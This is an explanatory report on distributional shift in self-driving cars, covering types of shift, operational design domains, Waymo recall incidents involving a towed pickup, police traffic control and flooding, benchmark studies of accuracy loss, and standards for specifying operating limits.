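# Distributional shift in autonomous driving and safety assurance for very large fleets

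## What distributional shift means for a self-driving car

Much of the software that steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car comes from machine learning. A model learns what a cyclist looks like, for example, from recorded examples rather than a written rule. Engineers label each example with the right answer and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. They then test the model on examples they held back. A good score predicts how the model will do on the road only as far as the road resembles the examples. Distributional shift is the difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and the conditions it meets in use.

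Distributional shift affects both driverless and driver-supervised cars. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving within set limits, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. A driver assistance system, such as the product Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it and stay ready to take over. The statistics of shift are the same in both, but the driver has to handle a wrong output in a supervised car, while more software has to do so in a driverless one.

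### From a camera frame to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) splits the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The understand and decide stages use learned models. The following example traces a single frame from the front camera of a car travelling at 50 km/h at dusk, with a parked van ahead and a cyclist about to ride round it.

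Sensing turns light into a grid of millions of brightness values. Many cars add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the perception stage, a neural network converts the data into a list of objects, such as a stationary van 30 metres away and a cyclist 25 metres away moving at 4 metres a second. Another model then predicts where each object could be over the next few seconds, and might give a 70% chance that the cyclist swings out into the lane. Planning compares possible paths for the car, such as slowing behind the cyclist or moving over, and picks one by weighing collision risk, traffic rules and comfort. Prediction and planning together make up the "decide" stage, and either can be learned. In the control stage, conventional low-level controllers convert the path into a steering angle and a braking force, and by then the next frame is already waiting to be processed.

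An early mistake carries through to the later stages. If the perception network merges a cyclist with a van, the prediction model won't predict the cyclist's motion, and the planner will choose a path that is sensible for the scene it was given but doesn't account for the cyclist. The later stages can also have problems when perception labels every object correctly, because the objects may be arranged in a way the planner never met in training.

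Some companies do not keep the stages separate. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) compares modular designs like the one above with end-to-end designs, in which one network runs from sensor data to driving action, and with hybrids that keep the stages but train them together. According to the paper, end-to-end networks can perform and generalise better, but they are harder for engineers to explain and need extensive retraining to adapt. WeRide, a Chinese developer, sells a one-stage end-to-end system for consumer cars. Pony AI, also Chinese, further trains the model behind its driverless taxis and trucks by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulated traffic and the training procedure favours choices that turn out well. The company says it does this because records of human driving can take a model only so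 far with rare hazards. That may be true, but real traffic can differ from simulated traffic as well as from those records.

### Types of shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera frame, and y the correct answer for it, such as "cyclist" or a steering angle. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Their product is the joint distribution p(x, y), the full statistical description of the task. Standard machine learning assumes that training data and operational data are independent draws from the same p(x, y). Under distributional shift, that assumption fails, which can happen in several ways.

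In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same after sunset, but the contrast and brightness of the image are different. The same kind of shift happens when a camera mounting works loose, when fog is thicker than the designers planned for, or when a company ships a car designed for US roads to Britain.

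Distributional shift can occur even when the inputs are familiar. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and that 90% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in daylight. The miss rate on the test set is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If the same detector is used in a taxi that encounters half its pedestrians at night, the miss rate rises to 5.5%. The detector and the night conditions are the same, but the operational profile, meaning the share of driving spent in each kind of condition, has changed.

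In label shift, by contrast, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, does not. For example, a car that moves from a city with few cyclists to one with many will encounter cyclists more often, but each will look much as before. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) creates label shift artificially in a driving dataset where most steering angles are close to zero because most driving is straight. It does this by removing many of the straight-ahead examples and adding sharp left and right turns.

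Label shift can be harmful even if cyclists look the same in both cities, because a model's confidence partly reflects how common each class was in training. For example, a cyclist at dusk might be 20 times as likely as a piece of background clutter to appear as a certain kind of blur. If 1 in 100 things the detector examines is a cyclist, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 17% that such a blur is a cyclist. If 1 in 10 is a cyclist, the probability is about 69%. A model trained in a city with the lower rate will still output about 17% in a city with the higher rate, which may be too low for the planner to brake.

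In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the correct output for a given input changes, so p(y|x) is different. A round sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 km/h in France and 50 mph (about 80 km/h) in Britain. Much else also differs between the two countries, so a change in the law is a purer example. In September 2023 Wales cut its default limit on most street-lit residential roads from 30 to 20 mph, and the correct speed for the same view of the same street changed overnight. Local custom can have the same effect. Ullrich and colleagues list pedestrian priority, honking norms and tolerance of traffic violations among the things that vary by country. A person waiting at the kerb may be about to step out in one place and content to stand there in another, and a more detailed image would not show which. Ullrich and colleagues therefore regard a single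 model that behaves identically everywhere as the wrong goal.

A car may also encounter classes of object that were absent from its training data. For example, a delivery robot may cross the road in front of a car whose detector recognises only cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. Many classifiers produce scores that must add up to one across the listed classes, so they label the robot as one of those classes, sometimes with high confidence. Hodge and colleagues use a new class as an example of label shift, although their formula for label shift changes only p(y). It is better to treat new classes separately from changes in class frequency. An engineer who knows that cyclists have become ten times as common can correct the model's probabilities with a little arithmetic, but no such correction exists for an object with no training examples.

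Researchers use the terms for distributional shift inconsistently. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists "distributional shift" and "domain shift" as other names for covariate shift, and treats changes in light and weather separately from semantic shift, a change in what the scene contains. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for label and concept shift together. A single event can also involve several kinds of shift. When a bridge closure sends a car through a tunnel, the light, the mix of objects and the rules may all change at once.

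Ullrich and colleagues conclude that in practice recognising a shift matters more than naming its type. That seems right for a car already on the road, but less so for the people who must repair the model. Ten thousand more night-time images may well correct a covariate shift, but they will not help the model handle a speed limit whose meaning has changed.

Not every shift does damage. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares real driving scenarios from different weeks in one region, under one version of the software. It trains a classifier to tell which week a scenario came from. If the weeks were alike, the classifier could only guess and would be right about half the time. Its accuracy averaged 53.4%, so the traffic had changed detectably, with differences in large vehicles cutting in, temporary roadworks and U-turns, among other things. The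 paper cautions, however, that a detectable change in scenarios does not necessarily change every performance measure by as much. Small shifts like these are normal on roads, and it is hard to identify the ones that matter.

### Inside the limits and still unfamiliar

Distributional shift is a property of a whole population of inputs, but a car has to handle one input at a time. Engineers call a single input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data by some stated measure of similarity. Being OOD is different from being outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, places, weather, light, speeds and traffic in which the developer designed the system to drive.

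Hodge and colleagues separate the two ideas with a picture of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. W contains C, the ODD. C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned, which is always an approximation. M contains holes, labelled B, where the model goes wrong even though the training data covered the case.

Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market.

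- A Chinese sign lies outside C. The developer never undertook to handle it.
- A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M. The car is exactly where it is supposed to be, and the model may still fail to recognise the sign.
- A third sign was adequately represented in the training images, but the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score, and the model failed to learn that one sign. It falls in B.

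Good operating limits would not prevent every distributional shift. When a car meets the rare sign, a check on location, weather and road type would find nothing wrong. The sign in B poses a different problem, because a comparison with the training data could classify it as familiar.

Conditions can also be familiar to the models but outside the operating limits, and the nested picture has no obvious place for this case. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo removed freeway trips from its service across the US in November 2026, after its driverless cars had repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. An open freeway on a dry afternoon looks the same as it did in October, when those cars were driving on it, so it is still familiar to the models. But it is now outside the operating limits, so that part of M lies outside C. A car must therefore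 check separately whether it is allowed to be where it is and whether its models have learned those conditions.

### Driverless fleets and supervised cars

Engineers commonly grade driving automation from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation with no limits on where or when). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, the driver may stop watching under certain conditions but must take over on request. At level 4, the target for robotaxis, the system needs no human driver as long as it stays within its ODD. In terms of the nested regions, C would fill all of W at level 5.

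Driverless fleets are still small. The recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 Waymo vehicles, which Rivers takes to be the company's entire fleet. Waymo was offering driverless rides in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had about 4,100 level 4 vehicles a month later, according to its own third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). More than 2,300 of them were robotaxis, and the others included buses and street sweepers.

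Together, the three companies have a little over 9,500 robotaxis. Some may still carry a safety operator, because companies usually start with one in a new city. Two other operators are easier to measure by distance. Baidu's Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres in total without a driver by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026).

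Supervised driver-assistance fleets are much larger than driverless ones. Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* reports 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions worldwide in October 2026. An investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers an estimated 3,203,754 Tesla cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It concerns a simple covariate shift (sun glare and fog in front of the cameras) and whether the system warns the driver in time. WeRide has also delivered more than 100,000 systems for consumer cars, counting advanced level 2 and level 3 together. Evidence does not transfer easily between supervised and driverless cars, because a low crash rate under supervision reflects both the software and the drivers who corrected it.

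Fleet size matters because the cars share their software. A situation that one driver might meet once in a lifetime can come up every week somewhere in a large fleet, and whatever the software gets wrong in one car it will tend to get wrong in all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. On 20 April 2026, one empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross. Waymo then recalled both generations of its driving system, as it set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, because any of the cars could have done the same. Shared software also lets a repair reach the whole fleet, although a faulty update could spread just as widely. NHTSA recorded that every affected vehicle had received new maps and tighter weather limits by 20 April, which no regulator could expect of several thousand human drivers.

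## How unfamiliar conditions turn into failures

An unfamiliar input causes harm only when it leads to a wrong output that reaches the steering or the brakes. The error can start with degraded sensor data, a wrong prediction of how something will move, or a bad planning response to a hazard the perception software has already detected. Nearly all the documented cases come from Waymo's driverless cars, because Waymo owns its fleet and must notify NHTSA in writing whenever it recalls its software. In a supervised car, the driver usually corrects the mistake and often nobody outside the company learns of it, so there are far fewer public records of driver-assistance failures than one would expect from the size of those fleets.

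### Rain, snow and the sensors

Rain degrades a camera image in two ways. Drops on the lens blur or block part of the scene, while dark skies and wet roads change how the rest looks. Training on more images can help a model recognize pedestrians in dim light, but not pedestrians hidden by a drop on the lens.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared the scores of four camera-based object detectors in bad weather with their own scores in clear weather. Rain cut the scores by between 19% (Faster R-CNN, an older design) and 35% (DETR, which uses the transformer architecture). Snow cut them by 16% to 24%, and fog had little or no effect. The study concludes that lighting is the main limit on cameras across weather conditions, which might explain the odd fog result. If lighting is the main limit, part of the drop measured in rain may have come from darker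 skies.

*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a much smaller test of how a wet lens affects detection. The detector found the pedestrian every time in dry conditions but only 8.3% of the time in December rain under dense cloud. A device that uses air pressure to counter rain on the camera raised the rate to 41.6% without retraining the model. Those percentages are what 1 and 5 successes in 12 attempts would give, so the sample was probably too small for the exact values to be reliable.

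Detection sometimes improves in bad weather. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested lidar detection on two datasets of winter driving and found that accuracy rose as the snow grew heavier. Falling flakes added noise, but vehicles in heavy snow also returned many more laser points, which outweighed the noise. Yang and Bos suspect that snow settling on a car enlarges its surface and scatters light in all directions, whereas bare paint and glass reflect much of it away like a mirror. They have not yet tested that explanation. They warn against sorting test results into broad bins such as "light snow" and "heavy snow", because each bin mixes several physical changes that can have opposite effects on detection.

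None of these experiments involved a crash. The closest case on public roads is NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's supervised system performs in glare and fog.

### A pickup facing the wrong way

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

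The pickup faced backwards, which put its steerable front wheels at the rear of the combination. Those wheels were turned, so the pickup travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck rather than in line behind it. Waymo explained in a blog post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), that this "persistent orientation mismatch" led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Neither document suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup.

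Waymo has not described the path its software predicted. A model trained on ordinary trailers might have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line and clear the lane. A model that relied on which way a vehicle faces might have predicted that the pickup would drive off in that direction. Either error would have led the planner to plan for a gap that never opened. It is also unclear why the cars did not correct course as they approached, since prediction software updates its forecast many times a second. The recall report lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

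The second collision was a common-cause failure. Both cars ran the same prediction software, and the first collision did not make the second car any safer.

Waymo called the towing arrangement "exceptionally rare", and by February 2024 its cars had driven more than 10 million miles with nobody at the wheel. One event in that distance is weak evidence about the rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 2 million miles to one in 400 million. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo's fleet, now ten times that size, should encounter such a tow about ten times as often.

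### Police who override the usual rules

Predictors have to handle traffic police, whose behaviour seldom appears in ordinary driving data. On California freeways, a patrol car sometimes joins the traffic, turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this "traffic break" holds vehicles back while crews clear debris or a crash. Rivers reports that in November 2026 a Waymo car caught behind a traffic break tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

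The first traffic break Hogan encountered after moving to California confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. He had no experience of the manoeuvre, only a general idea of what police lights mean. A model trained mostly on ordinary traffic may instead have learned that a slow car drifting out of a lane leaves room to pass. It is not public whether the Waymo car misread the patrol car's intention or read it correctly and planned badly.

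Officers who direct traffic by hand cause a related problem. They temporarily change the correct response to a familiar sight, such as a green light, which is a small concept shift. Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

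When an officer raises a hand, a human driver treats the instruction as in force until the officer changes it, even if a passing bus blocks the view. Software that interprets each frame separately would lose the instruction when the bus hid the officer. That would explain the collision, but so would software that retained the instruction and misjudged the other traffic. Waymo's brief description is consistent with both explanations.

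### The flooded road

The flood recall is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard and responding to it wrongly. On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Nobody was hurt.

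Slowing down alone did very little to reduce the risk here, because deep moving water can carry off a slow car as easily as a fast one. It is a sensible response to many other hazards, since it reduces the damage from a pothole and gives the car more time to avoid debris.

A simple model shows how a planner can choose wrongly even after a correct detection. Let q be the probability that the water is too deep, F the harm from driving into deep water, and S the harm from stopping when the water is shallow. Driving on has an expected harm of q × F, and stopping has an expected harm of (1 − q) × S, so the car should stop whenever q is greater than S / (S + F). If F is 99 times S, the threshold is 1%. With these invented numbers, the car should stop even if the water is only "potentially" impassable. Stopping on a 40 mph road can do real harm because the next driver may not expect it, but that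 harm would have to be very large to make driving on the better choice.

Within this model, the Waymo car may have estimated that the water was shallow, or underestimated the harm a mistake could cause. It may instead have followed a fixed rule to slow down for water, without making the comparison the model describes. Waymo left the cause blank on the recall form, as it had for the towed pickup.

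Under any of these explanations, better novelty detection would have been of limited help. The car had already detected flood water on that road, and an out-of-distribution detector would have added only a less specific warning that something ahead was unusual. That warning could have helped only if the developers had made it trigger a stronger response than the flood detection did, and they could have made the flood detection trigger that response instead.

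Waymo's interim repair kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. The final remedy was still in development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). On 20 May a storm flooded roads in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up. Waymo said official alerts were only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring, but it did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

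Rachael Knudsen, a member of the newspaper's staff, was riding in a Waymo car that got stuck three times that day. By her account, it first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through. The stop in the car park looks like a response failure, since the manoeuvre meant to keep the car safe put it in the water. Driving into the flooded road at normal speed looks more like a missed detection, because the San Antonio car had at least slowed down. Her account is a passenger's impression, not a vehicle log, but it suggests that fixing the response alone would not have been enough. By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in five cities, including San Antonio, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

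### Measuring the loss under controlled conditions

Road incidents show that unfamiliar conditions can cause failures, but not how much accuracy a model loses on average. Researchers measure that loss by training a model on one part of a dataset and testing it on another part that differs in a known way.

Early work changed the road layout or several conditions together. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos et al., 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, a set of simulated scenes with road layouts absent from the planner's training. The Shifts dataset (2021) uses real traffic. It has 388,406 training sequences and 36,804 test sequences, each ten seconds long, and the model must predict the last five seconds from the first five. According to *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), the test set adds two cities that are absent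 from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. These combined changes make the test demanding, but a poor prediction on a snowy street in Ann Arbor could be due to the snow, the street or both.

Researchers have recently tried harder to isolate one change. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIM, which uses recorded drives from four cities and is a standard benchmark for end-to-end planners. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes were within 4 metres of a training scene, so a planner could score well partly by memorising the street. They split the same data again so that training and test scenes came from separate areas, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each planner once on each split, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had been trained on. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a scene can score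 zero if the planned path leaves the road or causes a collision.

| Planner | Score with the original training set | Score with the geographically separate set | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

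Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its 1.5-point loss roughly indicates how much the change of training data lowers scores for reasons other than memory. The planners with sensors lost more than twice as much. Most of the difference came from scenes that failed outright, and DiffusionDrive's share of zero scores rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Poh and colleagues also separated the scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot in the same direction. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points in scenes where one had and 0.7 points in the rest. The original training set had improved the planners' performance on particular streets but had hardly improved their general driving ability.

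Some of the planners also draw a map of the road around the car, and those trained on the original set drew road that no camera could see. Remembering roads this way could be useful in a robotaxi that works the same streets every day, but it could also be dangerous after a road crew moves the kerb, although the experiment did not test that.

Not every study finds this effect. Poh and colleagues cite one in which Löwens and others removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark that partly re-renders scenes from positions the recording car never occupied. When Poh and colleagues left out Pittsburgh and tested on the original recordings, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. They did not repeat the test with DrivoR or with re-rendered scenes, so the disagreement is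 unresolved. I still expect a planner to do worse in a city missing from its training data, but the size of the loss depends on the test.

A move to another country can worsen performance more. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive planner only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. The planner's collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Singapore drives on the left, so the planner faced different traffic rules as well as different scenery.

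The Boston figures may also overstate performance. Both cities' data come from the nuScenes dataset, and its usual division has the same flaw as NAVSIM, with about 85% overlap between training and test locations. When Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive on a geographically separate division of nuScenes, its mapping accuracy fell by 59% with no change of country. Some of the apparent drop in performance in Singapore is therefore probably due to leaving streets the model had memorised.

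Changes in the surrounding traffic are harder to isolate. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's public motion dataset and held back for testing the 15% with the most "background" road users, whom human annotators had judged irrelevant to what the self-driving car did. They then deleted those road users from the test scenes. Four learned predictors got worse, although the deletion should barely affect a model that has learned what matters in traffic. Each predicts six possible paths for a vehicle, and the error is the distance from the best path's endpoint to the vehicle's true position. That error rose by 21% to 27%, compared with changes of about 1% when the researchers split the same data at random. Wayformer's error, for example, rose from 2.43 to 2.94 metres.

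Deleting irrelevant cars does not explain all of the loss of accuracy. The researchers also tested a simple predictor that used no information about the map or other road users, and its error rose by 12%. The deletions could not have affected this predictor, so the held-back scenes must have been harder to predict even without them. Perhaps half of the learned models' loss of accuracy came from this added difficulty. The results also depend on the measure used. For three of the four models, the rate at which predicted paths ran into other road users fell by a third or more, probably because there were fewer road users left to hit.

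These losses are on different scales, so they don't show whether a new city is harder than a wet road. They also come from research models tested on recordings, where other drivers cannot react to the planner. A robotaxi has more sensors, more training data and additional layers of checking. The experiments establish that a model can score well on ordinary tests and still perform substantially worse in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't measure that loss for any commercial fleet.

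### Distributional shift or an ordinary defect?

A sceptic could say that the road incidents are ordinary software defects and that "distributional shift" makes them sound better than they are. Recall law doesn't settle the question. A recall is a notice of a safety defect whatever its cause, so the towed pickup incident and a typing error in the braking code would be reported on the same form.

The categories also overlap. Hodge and colleagues list system faults among the causes of covariate shift, and one of their examples is a module that works in Celsius inside a system designed for Fahrenheit. This is a bug, but it also causes a shift because the model receives temperatures unlike those in its training data.

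For diagnosis, a stricter rule is more useful. A failure counts as distributional shift if it passes two tests:

1. The failure disappears when engineers replay the event with the same software and replace only the unusual feature with a familiar one.
2. That feature, or that combination of features, was scarce or absent in the training and test data.

If the failure still occurs when engineers replace the unusual event with a familiar one, the event merely exposed an ordinary defect. If the failure disappears but the training data included plenty of similar unusual events, the model failed to learn from them, and collecting more is unlikely to fix it. Engineers checking the data for similar events need to count combinations of features, because counts of single features can be misleading. One dark traffic light is common, but a whole district of them, as in San Francisco's power outage of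 December 2025, is not.

Unfamiliar conditions probably caused the failure involving the towed pickup. Waymo attributed the wrong prediction to the persistent angle between the pickup and the tow truck, which suggests that its software would have correctly predicted the motion of a pickup towed straight behind. Waymo also described the arrangement as exceptionally rare. The evidence does not include a count of similar tows in the training data.

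Unfamiliar conditions probably did not cause the problem behind Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again too early. School buses are common in American traffic, and the cars had recognised that they should stop.

Engineers would need to run a second replay of the intersection scene, with the same obstruction hiding an ordinary pedestrian instead of the officer. If the software lost track of the pedestrian too, the fault would lie in how it retains information about hidden people and would have little to do with the first person being a police officer.

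The flood is the hardest case to classify, because replacing the water with dry road removes both the hazard and the novelty. A fairer comparison is a familiar hazard that also requires a stop, such as a fallen tree across the lane. If the car stops for the tree but only slows for water it has flagged as impassable, its response to water is at fault. Distributional shift could still be the cause if a learned planner had seen too few floods. But Waymo's software could already detect flood water, so its developers had evidently considered floods, and choosing the wrong response to a foreseen hazard is a design error. On the public evidence, I lean towards calling it an ordinary defect.

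The right repair depends on the cause of the failure. More recordings of odd tows might well have fixed the pickup problem, but a planner with the wrong rule for deep water needs a new rule, no matter how many floods its cameras have recorded. Only Waymo has the logs and training data to run these tests, and it gave no cause in either the pickup or the flood reports.

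## Defining the operating limits and checking them on the road

Developers can limit where and when a system drives, as Waymo did with its driverless cars after the San Antonio flood. A limit works only if it is defined precisely and the car or its operator can tell during a trip that conditions are about to exceed it.

### Writing limits that a computer can check

Developers state a system's operating limits in its operational design domain (ODD). The main standard for describing an ODD is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), still in its first edition. An earlier British specification, PAS 1883:2020, informed that standard, and its replacement, *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), is a guide to applying it. In April 2025, the car-industry standards association ASAM released OpenODD 1.0.0 (ASAM, 2025), which defines machine-readable formats so that one company's simulator can read another company's ODD. ISO 34503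 applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, while OpenODD also covers driver assistance.

ISO 34503 arranges driving conditions in a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers things that stay put, such as roads and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. Each branch divides into narrower categories until it reaches something an instrument can measure, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour. A developer may stop at a broader category, but under *PAS 1883:2020* (Khastgir, 2020), one who writes only "rain" has to handle every kind of rain listed beneath it.

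Here is a short specification for a driverless taxi, with invented numbers. Each visibility limit is the car's stopping distance plus about 20%. The stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. I assume that t is 1 second and that a is 6 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Road type | Rain (mm/h) | Maximum speed | Stopping distance | Minimum visibility |
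|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 0 to 8 | 50 km/h | 38 m (wet) | 45 m |
| Motorway | Under 0.1 | 110 km/h | 108 m (dry) | 130 m |
| Motorway | 0.1 to 4 | 80 km/h | 84 m (wet) | 100 m |

The taxi is inside its ODD when it meets every condition in at least one row. Suppose it is driving on a motorway at 95 km/h, with rain of 2 mm/h and 140 metres of visibility. The specification permits that speed on a dry motorway and that much rain at a lower speed, but not both together, so the taxi is outside its limits. Khastgir gives a similar example of a system that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain.

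This specification also fails to account for roads that stay wet after rain. The second row applies as soon as the rain stops, so the taxi is allowed to speed up to 110 km/h on a wet road. It would then need 147 metres to stop but might see only 130 metres ahead. ISO 34503 lists the road surface separately from rainfall, and a safe specification would need limits on both.

The rainfall figure is ambiguous too, because it has no averaging period. Twenty minutes at 12 mm/h followed by forty dry minutes averages 4 mm/h over the hour. The British guide, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind over space and time.

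*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that checks such rules automatically. It translates them from YAML, a human-readable text format, into logical statements for a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the statements true. In the paper's example, a parking-assistance system needs a curved space more than 12 metres long. The rules exclude any space that has both a bad surface (a puddle or snow) and a bad location (on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane). A curved 13-metre space on a snow-covered shoulder is long enough but excluded, so the solver correctly rejected it.

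A solver can find contradictions in a specification, but it cannot determine whether the rules are the right ones. In the parking example, snow excludes a space only if the location is also bad. The developers may have intended this, but someone skimming the list of "unsupported" conditions could easily assume that snow alone is enough.

Missing readings are a more serious problem, because the tool tests whether the rules and the current readings can all be true together. If a sensor failed and the car supplied no reading for the road surface, the solver could set the surface to dry and the check would pass. A safer check would fail if any possible value of the missing reading put the car outside its limits.

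### Too many combinations to test

Rules let an author permit many conditions without listing every combination, but someone still needs evidence that the car drives safely in all of them. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Driving for one hour in each would take a single car nearly 120 years without stopping. A fleet of 4,488 cars could log that many hours in ten days, but most of those hours would fall into a few common combinations.

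Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. Engineers choose tests so that every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Since each test covers 45 of them, 28 well-chosen tests are enough. Engineers then have to replace any tests that describe impossible conditions, such as heavy snow at 30°C.

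Running so few tests relies on the assumption that one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. There are 7,680 three-way combinations, and 28 tests can include at most 3,360 of them, or 44%. The tests could easily miss a failure that needs rain, darkness and worn lane markings together. Pairwise tests can find bad interactions between two conditions in few runs, but 28 successful runs would be very weak evidence for carrying passengers under a million combinations.

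### The limits that California approved

Regulators have accepted limits that contain far fewer numbers than the taxi specification above. On 21 November 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded ODD for Waymo's driverless service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, reproduces it. The ODD covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit and every hour of the day. It also covers "all rain, fog, and other conditions", except that driverless cars may not operate when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The amendment added territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, but did not change the other limits, which had been in place since March 2025.

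"Widespread" has no numerical threshold, so two dispatchers could disagree about whether cars may use the same icy street. "All rain" is clear but very broad. Under Khastgir's rule, it would commit Waymo to driving in the heaviest rain on record, although the filing does not adopt that rule.

The approved ODD is an outer boundary. A clause on "dynamic operating parameters" allows Waymo to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. This lets the company react within hours, without waiting for a new permit. But the filing gives no thresholds for these tighter limits, so an outsider cannot check whether Waymo set them sensibly or whether its cars stayed within them.

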